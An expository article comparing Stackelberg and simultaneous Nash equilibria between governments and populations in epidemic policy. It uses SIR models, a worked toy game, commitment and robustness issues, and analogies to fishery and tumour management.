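# Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in epidemic policy: who moves first and what a government can achieve

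## Epidemics as games between a government and a population

In a Stackelberg model of an epidemic, a government commits to a policy, taking into account how the population will respond, and the population observes the policy and responds. In a simultaneous Nash model, neither side moves first, and each does what serves it best given what it expects the other to do. Both models come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The government's policies might be school closures, limits on gatherings or vaccine subsidies. The population chooses whom to meet, whether to wear a mask and whether to get vaccinated.

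Mathematical models of epidemics go back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, but models that include people's decisions are recent, as Huang and Zhu (2022) note in their review *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision-Making*. Two of their reasons for using game theory are that computing one central plan for a huge population soon becomes intractable, and that self-interested people may not follow the protocol an authority suggests. Much of the older work on optimal control assumes perfect compliance, which Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), in *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint*, describe as common in models where a central planner picks the strength of an intervention.

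### The SIR model

Nearly all of this literature builds on the SIR model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people (the last group usually includes the dead). If $s$, $i$ and $r$ are their shares of the population, then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma i.$$

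A new infection takes one susceptible and one infected person, so the rate of new infections is proportional to the product $si$. The transmission rate $\beta$ combines how often people meet with how easily the disease passes between them. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the share of infected people who recover each day, so an infection lasts $1/\gamma$ days on average. The basic reproduction number, $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$, is the number of people one case infects while everybody else is still susceptible. Prevalence, the infected share $i$, grows while $R_0 s$ exceeds 1. The simple version assumes that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else and that immunity lasts.

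Suppose an infection lasts ten days ($\gamma = 0.1$) and $\beta = 0.25$, so that $R_0 = 2.5$. On a day when 1% of people are infected and almost all the rest are susceptible, about 0.25% of the population catches the disease and 0.1% recovers, so prevalence rises by 0.15 percentage points. *Nash epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2024) gives the peak prevalence as $1 - (1 + \ln R_0)/R_0$ for an epidemic that starts from a handful of cases and in which behaviour doesn't change. Here the peak is 23%, and 89% of the population has had the disease by the end. If $\beta$ is 40% lower throughout, $R_0$ falls to 1.5, the peak to 6% and the total to 58%.

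### Why people take too little care

A cut of that size does not require a lockdown. *Optimal incentives to mitigate epidemics* (Aurell, Carmona and colleagues, 2020) gives each person a "contact factor" between 0 and 1, and the chance of transmission when two people meet is proportional to the product of their factors. If everyone goes out a little over a fifth less than usual, each factor drops to about 0.775 and the product to about 0.6. So $\beta$ depends partly on people's choices, and a model must account for those choices to forecast an epidemic.

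In the usual account, people weigh the cost of caution against their own risk. Suppose an infection would cost someone the equivalent of $1,000, and skipping a party would lower her chance of catching the disease by one percentage point. Staying at home is worth $10 to her, so she goes if she values the party at $15. But if each case leads to one further case that would not have happened otherwise, and that case is equally costly to its victim, her staying at home is worth $20 to society, and she ought to have stayed. The extra $10 is an externality, a cost of her behaviour that falls on other people. Its true size is hard to estimate, because someone who avoids infection this week may catch the disease from somebody else next month.

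The problem is starker for people who are already infected. Distancing "confers no personal benefit" on them (Lynch, Schnyder and colleagues, 2026, *The theory of epidemics with altruism*), although their distancing is what protects everyone else. In such a model, a purely selfish person with symptoms has no reason to stay at home.

In the model in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic* (Reluga, 2010), people who distance out of self-interest, with no vaccine or other intervention, recover at most 30% of the cost of infection. This figure alone does not measure the externality, because distancing is itself costly and even a perfectly coordinated population would not recover the full cost.

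Lynch and colleagues model people who each put some weight on what happens to others, from zero (pure self-interest) to one (a stranger counts as much as oneself). At a weight of one, individual choices produce the planner's optimum, the best outcome that a single authority could reach if it controlled everyone's behaviour. A much smaller weight can still keep the disease suppressed. When one person in 100,000 is infected at the start, a weight of about 1/100,000 can sustain an outcome in which infected people isolate and the disease doesn't take off. But over much of the range of weights that can sustain this outcome, a second outcome is equally stable, in which infected people mostly carry on as usual and the disease runs through a large part of the population. A little altruism therefore doesn't guarantee suppression, and a government still has plenty to do.

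### Best responses and equilibria

A player's best response is the choice that serves them best, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice, but the outcome is not necessarily a good one.

The Stackelberg equilibrium comes from *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934), in which the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed a market where one firm sets its output and a rival sees it before setting its own. For example, two firms might have no production costs and face a price equal to 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one of them can commit to 6 units first, the other's best response is 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

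Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would earn more by cutting back from 6 to 4.5, so 6 is not its best response to 3. But a follower who expected the cutback would produce more than 3, and the leader would lose its advantage. The leader profits from producing 6 units only because it cannot change that amount later. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, requires that the leader's commitment be absolute and that the follower see it before acting. Merely stating a plan will not work where the leader would gain by dropping it, since the follower can work that out too.

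In an epidemic the leader is usually a government and the followers number in the millions. They respond to the policy and also to each other, because one person's risk depends on how everyone else behaves. Vasal and Berry (2022) set up their *Master Equation for Discrete-Time Stackelberg Mean Field Games with single leader* in this way, with a leader who chooses vaccine subsidies as one of the examples. (A mean-field game is a game among so many players that none of them can move the average.)

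Write $g$ for the policy, $a$ for the behaviour of the population, and $c(a', a, g)$ for the cost to one person who does $a'$ while everyone else does $a$. Behaviour $a^*(g)$ is a population equilibrium under policy $g$ if

$$c(a^*, a^*, g) \le c(a', a^*, g) \quad \text{for every alternative } a'.$$

The government has a cost of its own, $C(g, a)$, which might add up infections, lost output and public spending. As leader it solves

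$$\min_g \; C\big(g,\, a^*(g)\big).$$

This is one optimisation nested inside another, because the government has to work out the equilibrium that each policy it considers would bring about. In Liu and Dayanıklı's version, $g$ consists of social-distancing guidelines and a vaccination rate, both of which can change over time. People choose how much to socialise and bear a cost if they depart from the guideline. The government bears costs for infections, for straying from the levels that public health experts recommend, and for overspending its budget.

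In a simultaneous equilibrium the government also minimises $C(g, a)$, but it takes $a$ as given, and $a$ happens to be the population's equilibrium response to the policy it ends up choosing. When policy and behaviour are single numbers that can vary smoothly, the difference comes down to one term:

$$\text{simultaneous: } \frac{\partial C}{\partial g} = 0, \qquad \text{Stackelberg: } \frac{\partial C}{\partial g} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial a}\frac{da^*}{dg} = 0.$$

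The extra term represents the government's influence on behaviour. Tighter rules may lower the risk and lead people to take fewer precautions, an effect called crowding out. A government that moves first accounts for this effect when it decides how tight to make the rules, while a government in a simultaneous game takes the public's caution as given.

The analysis so far assumes that each policy leads to a single population equilibrium. If a policy has two, as in the altruism model, the government's problem is not fully defined until we specify which one the population will reach. *A Scalable Bayesian Persuasion Framework for Epidemic Containment on Heterogeneous Networks* (2022), which studies what a government should tell the public, defines both an optimistic and a pessimistic Stackelberg equilibrium. The government compares policies by their best equilibrium in the optimistic version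 and by their worst in the pessimistic one. The two definitions can lead to different policies for the same disease. Liu and Dayanıklı avoid this problem by keeping the time horizon short enough to prove that each policy has exactly one equilibrium.

### Two comparisons under one name

"Nash" therefore has two easily confused meanings in this literature. It can refer to a game among individuals, under a given policy or none. Schnyder and colleagues use this meaning, and their Nash epidemics are epidemics in which the government takes no part. It can also refer to a game in which the government is a player and chooses at the same time as the population. Liu and Dayanıklı use this second meaning when they contrast Nash with Stackelberg, and they describe the Nash game as one where government and population play mutual best responses. The names below distinguish the possible outcomes.

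| Outcome | The policy | People's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Population equilibrium | Given from outside, or absent | Best response to the policy and to each other |
| Simultaneous equilibrium | Government's best response to people's behaviour | Best response to the policy they expect and to each other |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | Government's best choice, counting the response to each policy | Best response to the policy they see or foresee, and to each other |
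| Planner's optimum | One authority chooses it | The same authority chooses it |

Many papers compare a population without any policy to some kind of government optimum. *Recent Advances in Modeling and Control of Epidemics* (Roy, Singh and Narahari, 2023) is largely organised around a similar contrast, between people who faithfully follow a prescribed policy and people who play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. This is a sensible way to measure how much self-interest worsens outcomes, but it cannot be used to isolate the effect of the order of moves, because the two cases differ in whether anyone controls behaviour at all. Comparing no policy with a Stackelberg policy has the same limitation, since a subsidy that improves on no policy might have worked just as well if the government and the population had moved simultaneously. Measuring the value of moving first requires comparing the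 Stackelberg equilibrium with the simultaneous one under the same disease, payoffs and available measures.

### What it means to move first

"Moving first" is just as ambiguous. In ordinary speech it means acting early, which matters a great deal in an epidemic. Aurell and colleagues found that an early lockdown limits the spread more than later action does. But they found this in simulations where they set the policy themselves and observed how the population reacted, before they turned to the problem of a regulator who optimises. Acting early helps because of the way infections multiply, and it would help whether or not the government was a leader in Stackelberg's sense.

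In game theory, whether a game is simultaneous or sequential depends on what the players know when they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. Even if one commits to its strategy months before the other, the game is simultaneous as long as neither knows the other's choice when it decides.

A government that can foresee the public's response still cannot lead over a longer period unless it can commit to its future rules. A health ministry might have an excellent model of public behaviour but set its rules afresh every Monday. It knows that people will relax as cases fall, and it may even lead for a week at a time, if people see Monday's rules before they make their plans. But it cannot commit to next month's rules, which matter to people deciding today whether to postpone a wedding or install ventilation.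 Whatever the ministry promises now, they will act on what they think it will want to do by then.

A Stackelberg leader needs a commitment that others can see or foresee. For example, a legislature might pass a law that closes bars automatically once hospital admissions exceed a certain number. People can respond to the law from the day it passes, even if the bars close late in the epidemic or never, and the legislature could have changed their response by choosing a different number. The legislature would not be a Stackelberg leader if people would have expected the same closures whatever it wrote.

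The government in Liu and Dayanıklı's model makes an especially rigid commitment. It fixes the whole path of guidelines and vaccination rates at the start, from what it knows then, and does not revise the path as infections develop. In a model with no surprises, the government loses nothing by this, because it can calculate the course of the epidemic in advance. A real government would want a rule more like the one for the bars, which allows policy to respond to news about the disease while still binding the government in advance.

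## What moving first is worth

The following game isolates the value of moving first by changing only the order of moves. Its numbers are chosen to be easy to check by hand and don't represent any real disease.

### One game with five outcomes

The government picks a restriction $g$ that cuts everyone's contacts by the same amount. Person $i$ adds some voluntary caution $a_i$, which leaves her with exposure $x_i = 1 - a_i - g$. Write $A$ and $X$ for the population averages of caution and exposure. Because an infection takes two people, her risk is her own exposure times the average exposure, and she chooses $a_i$ to minimise

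$$x_i X + \frac{a_i^2}{2}.$$

She takes $X$ as given, since one person among millions cannot move it. An extra unit of caution then saves her $X$ and costs her $a_i$, so she stops at $a_i = X$. Everyone else reasons the same way, so $A = X$, and since $X = 1 - A - g$,

$$A = X = \frac{1-g}{2}.$$

Each unit of restriction displaces half a unit of caution, so exposure falls by half a unit instead of a whole one.

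The government minimises $C = X^2 + A^2/2 + g^2$. The first two terms are the average burden on people from infection and from their own caution, and the third is the burden of the restriction.

With no policy at all, $g = 0$ and people settle at $A = X = 1/2$. A naive government expects no voluntary caution, so it minimises $(1-g)^2 + g^2$ and picks $g = 1/2$. In a simultaneous game the government takes $A$ as given. More restriction saves it $2X$ per unit and costs $2g$, so it sets $g = X$, and together with $A = X$ this puts all three at $1/3$. A Stackelberg leader first substitutes the public's response into its own cost, which becomes

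$$C(g) = \tfrac{3}{8}(1-g)^2 + g^2,$$

and this is lowest at $g = 3/11$. A planner who controls caution as well counts the full saving of $2X$ from each unit of it, and so chooses $A = 2X$ and $g = X$.

| Case | Restriction $g$ | Caution $A$ | Exposure $X$ | Cost $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.375 |
| Naive government | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.344 |
| Simultaneous equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.278 |
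| Stackelberg equilibrium | 3/11 | 4/11 | 4/11 | 0.273 |
| Planner's optimum | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.250 |

Moving first lowers the cost by only about 0.005, which closes 2/11 of the gap between simultaneous play and the planner's optimum. A government that doesn't move first can still achieve 95% of the leader's gain over having no policy.

The government restricts less when it leads than it does in the simultaneous game, which results in more exposure but a lower total loss. The combined loss from infection and caution is higher, at 0.198 compared with 0.167 in the simultaneous equilibrium, but the loss from restriction falls by more, from 0.111 to 0.074.

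The fraction 2/11 depends on how costly restrictions are. If they cost $kg^2$ instead of $g^2$, leading closes a share

$$\frac{1+3k}{(1+k)(3+8k)}$$

of the gap. This comes to 28% when $k = 1/4$ and 7% when $k = 4$. It never exceeds a third, and it gets close to a third only when restrictions are almost free and the gap itself is tiny. Other games would give other numbers, but nothing guarantees that the advantage is large.

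The naive government reaches the simultaneous equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting to the latest data on behaviour, without considering how its own rules affect that behaviour. It starts at $g = 1/2$, finds that people are taking caution of $1/4$, and relaxes to $3/8$, which is best if caution stays where it is. Caution then rises to $5/16$, the government relaxes again to $11/32$, and the restriction converges to $1/3$. The government won't stay at $3/11$ even if it gets there by chance, because caution is then $4/11$ and the best restriction at that level of caution is $7/22$, or about 0.32. A leader is tempted to break its announced policy for the same reason.

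### Moving after the crowd

Now suppose people choose their caution first and the government sets $g$ after seeing the average. The public would then seem to have the leader's advantage. The government will respond with $g = (1-A)/2$, and a leader in the public's position would take this into account.

But the public consists of many people, and none of them is in that position. In a city of a million, a person who takes one more unit of caution raises the average by a millionth of a unit and loosens the restriction by half a millionth. She ignores this effect and sets $a_i = X$ as before. The government sets $g = X$, so $a_i$, $g$ and $X$ all return to $1/3$.

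*Equilibrium and government commitment* (Bassetto, 2005) gives the general reason, which is that a government facing a very large number of households cannot detect what any single one does, so each household treats policy as independent of its own actions. *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games* (Barthélemy and Mengus, 2024) adds an opening announcement to this order of moves. The government announces how it will react to the public's average behaviour, people act, and then the government acts, incurring a loss if it departs from the announcement. When that loss is zero, the announcement makes no difference, and the government does whatever is best for it once people have acted.

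The result depends on the followers being small and anonymous. A national employers' federation could do less about infection at work, knowing that the government would then do more. Fines on individuals would also change the game, because a person's own conduct would then affect how the government treats her. Barthélemy and Mengus exclude this by assuming that only average conduct is public information.

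### Which way a leader shifts policy

In the small game, the leader's extra term, $\frac{\partial C}{\partial a}\frac{da^*}{dg}$, equals $X/2$. A unit of caution is worth $2X$ to society, but the person who takes it receives only $X$, so at the population equilibrium one more unit would lower total cost by $X$. A unit of restriction removes half a unit of caution. Through this effect, each unit of restriction raises total cost by $X/2$, which the leader takes into account and the government in the simultaneous game overlooks.

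More generally, a leader shifts policy in whichever direction brings more of the behaviour that individuals undersupply. Restrictions crowd out caution, so a leader restricts less than a government in a simultaneous game would. It makes more use of measures that encourage caution, such as subsidies. Strictly, this rule gives only the direction of the first small step away from the simultaneous equilibrium, but the whole move goes the same way if the leader's cost has a single local minimum, as it does here.

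The same mechanism operates in more detailed epidemic models. In Liu and Dayanıklı's equilibrium, infected and recovered people socialise exactly as much as their guidelines allow. Susceptible people socialise less than their own guideline allows, and the gap grows with the number of infected people in circulation. A stricter guideline for the infected makes going out safer, so susceptible people socialise more, moving closer to their limit.

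Leading is worth nothing if either factor is zero. One factor is zero when behaviour doesn't respond to the policy, because the government then has no response to anticipate. The other is zero when individuals already weigh the full social cost of what they do. If each person in the small game cared about strangers as much as about herself, she would set $a_i = 2X$, and each unit of restriction would crowd out two thirds of a unit of caution, more than before. Yet the simultaneous and the Stackelberg government would both choose $g = 1/4$ and reach the planner's optimum, because the last bit of caution that people give up would have done society as much harm as good. This requires the government and the public to weigh harms and benefits in the same way. A ministry that worries about hospital beds more than its citizens do would still have a reason to lead.

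### Managers of fish and tumours

Biologists make the same comparison for followers that evolve. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways to manage a fish stock, a pest or a tumour. A naive manager applies a constant, aggressive treatment, such as the highest dose a patient can tolerate. A Nash manager predicts how the treatment will change the population's size, but takes its members' traits as fixed. A Stackelberg manager also predicts how those traits will evolve.

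In one fishery, the fish evolve the size at which they mature. The Nash manager fishes hard and ends up with small fish, while the Stackelberg manager fishes less, gets bigger fish and makes more money. In another, the fish keep the trait that best suits their habitat as long as harvesting effort stays below about 0.45. Above that threshold, they split into two types that are both harder to catch. If the Nash effort is below the threshold, the Stackelberg manager chooses the same effort, because there is no evolutionary response to anticipate. If it is above, the Stackelberg manager sets effort exactly at the threshold.

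In Stein and colleagues' model, a physician picks a constant dose of a cancer drug. The patient's quality of life falls as the tumour's size, the cells' resistance and the drug's toxicity increase. For the parameters they use, the disease progresses under the maximum dose, while the Nash and Stackelberg doses both stabilise the tumour. The Stackelberg dose is lower than the Nash dose and leaves less resistance and a better quality of life. When they remove resistance from the physician's objective, the Nash and Stackelberg doses are the same.

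The Nash and Stackelberg strategies provably agree if the trait doesn't respond to the manager, which is the first of the two cases above. They also agree if the manager cares only about population size and the trait's effect on size cancels out at the evolutionary equilibrium. This happens, for example, when an organism's fitness depends on the number of other organisms but not on their traits. Selection then pushes the population to the largest size that the treatment allows, and near that maximum a small change in the trait barely changes the size. Similarly, when people are fully altruistic, a small change in caution makes almost no difference to social cost.

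Stein and colleagues observe that in the models studied so far, the Stackelberg manager tends to be more moderate than the Nash manager. The small epidemic game fits this pattern, but the pattern is not a general rule for epidemics. Moderation helps when the response works against the manager, as resistance does. A subsidy that encourages caution produces a response that helps the manager, which is a reason to be less moderate.

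People also differ from fish and tumour cells in that they act on what they think the government will do later. Fish and tumour cells adapt to past treatment and cannot anticipate next year's dose, so a physician only has to maintain the policy.

The need for information carries over most directly to epidemic policy. The Stackelberg manager has to know which trait will evolve and how fast, and Stein and colleagues point out that for many tumours nobody knows this. They suggest starting with the Nash policy and using it to learn how the tumour responds. A health ministry that doesn't know how strongly people react to its rules could do the same.

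### Why leading cannot hurt, and when it can

Let $g^N$ and $a^N$ be the policy and the behaviour in a simultaneous equilibrium. People are playing best responses there, so $a^N$ is a population equilibrium under $g^N$. If each policy has only one population equilibrium, then $a^*(g^N) = a^N$, and a leader who commits to $g^N$ gets exactly the simultaneous outcome. The leader's best policy can't be worse than this one:

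$$\min_g C\big(g, a^*(g)\big) \;\le\; C\big(g^N, a^*(g^N)\big) = C(g^N, a^N).$$

If the simultaneous-move game has several equilibria, the argument applies to each, so the leader does at least as well as in the equilibrium that is best for it.

The proof assumes that the leader knows $a^*(g)$. The naive government in the small game would do worse by committing to $g = 1/2$ than by playing simultaneously, with a cost of 0.344 instead of 0.278. A leader that misjudges the response less badly does better than in the simultaneous equilibrium only if its restriction lies between about 0.21 and 0.33.

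The leader must also be able to commit to the policy it wants. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* considers leaders who can commit only to a set of actions and choose within it later. If the available sets are intervals that divide up the whole range of actions, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get in simultaneous play and what it would get as a full Stackelberg leader. In the small game, a law that caps restrictions at $3/11$ works as well as full commitment, because the government would like to go higher and stops at the cap. A cap of 0.30 achieves most of the same benefit and leaves the government with a cost of 0.274. But with more general collections of sets, the leader can get less than its worst payoff in simultaneous play.

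In two-player games, the advantage of leading is robust. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, let the leader commit to choosing at random with fixed probabilities. The leader's possible equilibrium payoffs then form an interval that is at least as good for it as the set of its Nash payoffs. This interval is a single number except in games with special ties. Their *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) extends the analysis to three or more players, where most of the conclusions no longer hold.

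With several followers, a policy can have more than one population equilibrium, and the step $a^*(g^N) = a^N$ fails. Suppose a city can ventilate one of two covered markets, and people want to shop wherever everyone else shops. The city gains 5 if it ventilates the market the crowd uses, and nothing otherwise. In a simultaneous equilibrium where everyone uses the same market, the city correctly expects which one it is and gains 5. If the city has to commit first and shoppers don't care about ventilation, the crowd may gather in either market whatever the city does, so the city could ventilate the empty one and gain nothing.

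This is less of a problem with a single follower. If one person has two best responses, she is indifferent between them, so it is fairly reasonable to assume she will pick the one the leader prefers. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, point out that this assumption doesn't extend to a group, whose members may all be much better off in one equilibrium than in another. In their example, a leader and two followers each choose 0 or 1. The followers get nothing unless they both choose the same number, and the leader loses whatever they gain. The leader's payoffs are as follows:

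| Leader's choice | Both followers choose 0 | Both followers choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| 1 | −2 | −200 |

An optimistic leader compares −4 from choosing 0 with −2 from choosing 1, and chooses 1. The followers would then get 1 each by matching on 0 and 100 each by matching on 1, so they have a strong reason to match on 1, and the leader then loses 200. A pessimistic leader, whom Li and colleagues call robust, compares −6 from choosing 0 with −200 from choosing 1, chooses 0 and never loses more than 6.

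In a zero-sum game, the followers gain exactly what the leader loses, which poorly describes a public and its health ministry. But the altruism model of Lynch and colleagues shows that a bad equilibrium doesn't require a conflict of interest. In that setting, an optimistic government plans for suppression with nothing in place to bring it about.

*Mean Field Games in a Stackelberg problem with an informed major player* (2023) also takes a cautious approach, because the large player has to cope with any equilibrium the small players reach. It shows that a strategy worked out for infinitely many small players remains nearly optimal against a large finite number of them, whichever approximate equilibrium they are in.

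People rarely find the exact best response, so allowing for approximate equilibria can matter a good deal. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a robust leader can secure a payoff of 4 if the followers optimise exactly, but at most 1 if they may fall short of the optimum by an arbitrarily small amount.

A government that prepares only for the worst response may impose heavy restrictions on a public that would have cooperated. It can narrow the possibilities by asking which responses would last. *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2026) considers only responses that a small group of deviants cannot overturn. In one of its examples, the followers come in two types. The first type earns nothing against anyone, while the second earns nothing against the first and 1 against its own kind. A population made up entirely of the first type is a Nash equilibrium, and an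 optimistic leader who didn't check for stability would count on getting 1 from it. But a few followers of the second type would do better than the rest and take over, leaving the leader with 0. Li and colleagues mention a simpler option, where a leader who has a prediction of the followers' choice uses that instead.

### Committing to a rule

The city with two markets can do better than guessing by committing to a reaction instead of an action. If it commits to ventilating whichever market draws the crowd, it gains 5 either way.

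A rule can also remove an unwanted equilibrium. Barthélemy and Mengus find that in many games where people and government choose from a continuous range, even a very weak ability to commit is enough for this. Their main example is a central bank that would rescue banks in a crisis. If banks expect a rescue, they take more risk, and the rescue becomes necessary. The central bank would break a promise never to rescue anyone, but it can keep a promise to make the rescue slightly smaller than it will want to, because doing so does little harm. In a self-fulfilling equilibrium, each bank has chosen the risk that is best for it given the rescue it expects. A slightly smaller rescue therefore leads it to take less risk, and the original expectation is no longer fulfilled.

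When the choice is all or nothing, a slight change in policy usually won't change anyone's mind, and ruling out a bad equilibrium takes a stronger commitment. Deciding whether to get vaccinated is closer to this case than deciding how often to go out. Barthélemy and Mengus also warn that their result may fail if information is imperfect or the players interact repeatedly, and an epidemic usually involves both.

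A government must be able to carry out its rule in every situation the rule covers, including those it hopes to prevent. In one of Bassetto's examples, households decide how much to save, and a tax on the returns pays for public services. If nobody saves, there is no revenue, so the government can't keep a promise to provide the services regardless. If savings are also useless without those services, for example because the services include the police, then nobody saving is an equilibrium whatever the government promises.

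Contact tracing could run into the same problem. Suppose people get tested only if they expect tracers to follow up. If few people get tested, cases may multiply beyond what the tracers can handle, and a promise to follow up every case cannot rule out that outcome. Bassetto advises strengthening the government's ability to commit where a workable rule exists. Where none exists, the government needs additional instruments, which in this example might mean more tracers.

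## How a population responds to a given policy

A leader has to know $a^*(g)$, the behaviour that each policy would bring about. In the small game, finding it took a line of algebra because everyone chose once. In a real epidemic, people choose again every day, and today's choice depends on what they expect later. Someone gains little by avoiding the disease this week if she will probably catch it next month anyway, but she gains a great deal if a vaccine is due in three weeks.

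Reluga modeled this problem as a game in 2010, and many later models keep his structure. Each person takes the epidemic's course as given and plans how much caution to take at every moment to suit herself best. But that course results from everyone's plans, so in equilibrium, the best plan for a given course must produce that same course when everyone adopts it.

### Forward and backward in time

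The equations are easiest to follow in the version that Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing*, use. Time is in units of the average infection, so the recovery rate is 1, and the transmission rate $k(t)$ depends on how people behave at time $t$. In normal life $k = R_0$, and caution lowers it. The SIR equations become

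$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -k s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = k s i - i.$$

These are the forward equations, because they start from today's known numbers and run into the future.

One person can choose a level $\kappa$ that differs from the average $k$, and she then catches the disease at rate $\kappa i$. An infection costs her $\alpha$ in total. As long as she is susceptible, caution costs her $(R_0 - \kappa)^2$ per unit of time, so the first few contacts are cheap to give up and the last ones are expensive. Write $V(t)$ for the total cost that a person who is still healthy at time $t$ can expect from then on. It follows a backward equation:

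$$-\frac{dV}{dt} = (R_0 - \kappa)^2 + \kappa i\,(\alpha - V).$$

The right-hand side adds what she pays for caution now to her risk of infection now, multiplied by what an infection would cost her. That is $\alpha - V$ rather than $\alpha$, because someone who falls ill today no longer faces the costs that lay ahead of her while she was healthy. She picks the $\kappa$ that makes the sum smallest:

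$$\kappa = R_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha - V)\, i.$$

The equation is solved backward in time because $V$ is known only at the end. On the day a perfect vaccine reaches everyone, a healthy person can no longer be infected, so $V = 0$.

Suppose $R_0 = 4$, $\alpha = 400$ and 1% of people are infected. If a healthy person expects future costs of 200, she chooses $\kappa = 3$, a quarter below normal. If the vaccine is about to arrive, $V$ is close to zero and she chooses $\kappa = 2$. She is more careful even though the disease is no more common, because if she avoids infection now, she avoids it permanently.

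The two sets of equations have to be solved together, because $V$ depends on future prevalence, which depends on behaviour, which in turn depends on $V$. The usual method is to guess the course of the epidemic, work backward from the end to find $V$ and everyone's behaviour, and then run the epidemic forward with that behaviour. The result becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops changing. Reluga found a shortcut for his model, which was to integrate backward from the possible final states and keep the one that led to the known initial state.

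A government can alter almost every item in this calculation. A ban on large gatherings limits $\kappa$, a fine makes contacts more expensive, better treatment lowers $\alpha$, and an early vaccine order brings the end date forward. Solving the equations again for each policy $g$ gives $a^*(g)$. Some effects are unwelcome. For instance, better treatment gives people less reason to be careful.

In Reluga's results, people begin distancing only partway into the epidemic and stop before it is over. If distancing gives too little protection for what they give up, they never start. Distancing benefits them most when $R_0$ is around 2. If they know a vaccine will arrive soon enough, they keep distancing until it arrives, and they start earlier the sooner it is due.

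Real delivery dates are uncertain, so Schnyder and colleagues replaced the fixed date with a probability distribution. People distance more if they expect the vaccine earlier or are more certain when it will arrive. A vaccine that will probably arrive after the epidemic has ended hardly changes their behaviour. News about a vaccine's timetable can therefore change behaviour months before anyone receives a dose.

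### An exact solution

Researchers usually have to solve such models on a computer. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, found a case that has an exact solution. They changed one assumption, so that everybody pays for distancing, including the infected and the recovered. This suits a disease whose harm is serious but rare or delayed, so that people cannot tell whether they have already had it. They do know how common it is, perhaps from tests of sewage. The cost of an infection is fixed, the government takes no part, and any vaccine comes too late to matter. Behaviour in equilibrium is then

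$$k = R_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\, s_f\, i,$$

where $s_f$ is the share of the population that never catches the disease.

The formula is this simple because the factor $s$ cancels. A person who is healthy now will escape the disease with probability $s_f/s$. Otherwise she catches it later, so the expected benefit of avoiding it today is $\alpha s_f/s$. But she doesn't know whether she is still healthy. The probability that she is equals $s$, so her expected benefit is $s \cdot \alpha s_f/s = \alpha s_f$, which stays the same throughout the epidemic.

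Distancing is therefore proportional to prevalence. *Epidemics with Behavior* (2021) had already derived this with a quadratic cost of distancing and a fixed cost of infection. The 2025 solution adds a formula for the whole course of the epidemic. Schnyder and colleagues also describe distancing as proportional to the cost of infection, although $s_f$ rises somewhat with $\alpha$.

With $R_0 = 4$ and $\alpha = 400$ again, complete isolation for the length of one infection has a disutility of 16 in these units, so an infection is as bad as 25 such periods. The solution gives $s_f \approx 0.18$ and hence $k = 4 - 36i$, so each percentage point of prevalence cuts transmission by 9% of its normal level. Prevalence peaks at almost 8%, when $k$ is about 1.3, and 82% of people eventually catch the disease. Without distancing, the peak would be 40% and the total 98%.

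Yet people are hardly better off. The average person loses about 14% of the cost of an infection to distancing, so her total loss falls only from 98% of that cost to 96%. A government worried about full hospitals would still value the lower peak. Part of the loss from distancing arises because recovered people keep distancing needlessly, and Schnyder and colleagues expect a government would want mass testing to identify them.

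For milder diseases the response can be negligible. At $R_0 = 4$, people barely change their behaviour if $\alpha$ is below about 59. Between about 59 and 139, they distance for a short time, which lowers the peak but has little effect on the total number of cases. They distance for long enough to reduce the total substantially only if $\alpha$ is above about 139.

In this solution, a susceptible person's risk depends on her own caution and on prevalence, but not on how careful infected people are. *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) adds the caution of infected people. Distancing is still proportional to prevalence and to the perceived cost of infection, and it increases when susceptible people can do more to protect themselves. By this logic, people would be more willing to wear a mask that protects the wearer than one that mainly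 protects others.

### Is there only one response?

Reluga conjectured in 2010 that his game had a single equilibrium, in which case a leader would not have to guess among several. Olson and Reluga (2026), in *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics*, proved this for a simpler disease from which nobody recovers, so prevalence can only rise. Their model also assumes that people know whether they are infected, that complete isolation carries a fixed loss per day, and that a vaccine arrives on a known date.

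In the only equilibrium, people carry on as normal until a certain moment and then isolate completely until the vaccine comes. In one example, 2% of people are infected at the start, and the vaccine arrives after six units of time, each long enough for early cases to multiply by about 2.7. Each unit spent in isolation causes a sixth of the loss that an infection does. People carry on for 3.1 units, until 32% are infected, and isolate for the remaining 2.9. Someone healthy at the start has an expected loss equal to 64% of that from an infection, compared with 89% if nobody isolates. If the vaccine came much sooner, the risk would never become high enough to justify isolation. If it came much later, isolation would do little to reduce the total loss.

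Olson and Reluga also found that nobody free-rides in this game. The date when individuals choose to start isolating is also the best one for society. If everyone else isolates slightly earlier than planned, this helps a person only in the short interval before she isolates too, since afterwards she is safe at any prevalence. For a small enough change the benefit is negligible, so there is no externality at the equilibrium, and a government with the same goals would gain nothing by moving first.

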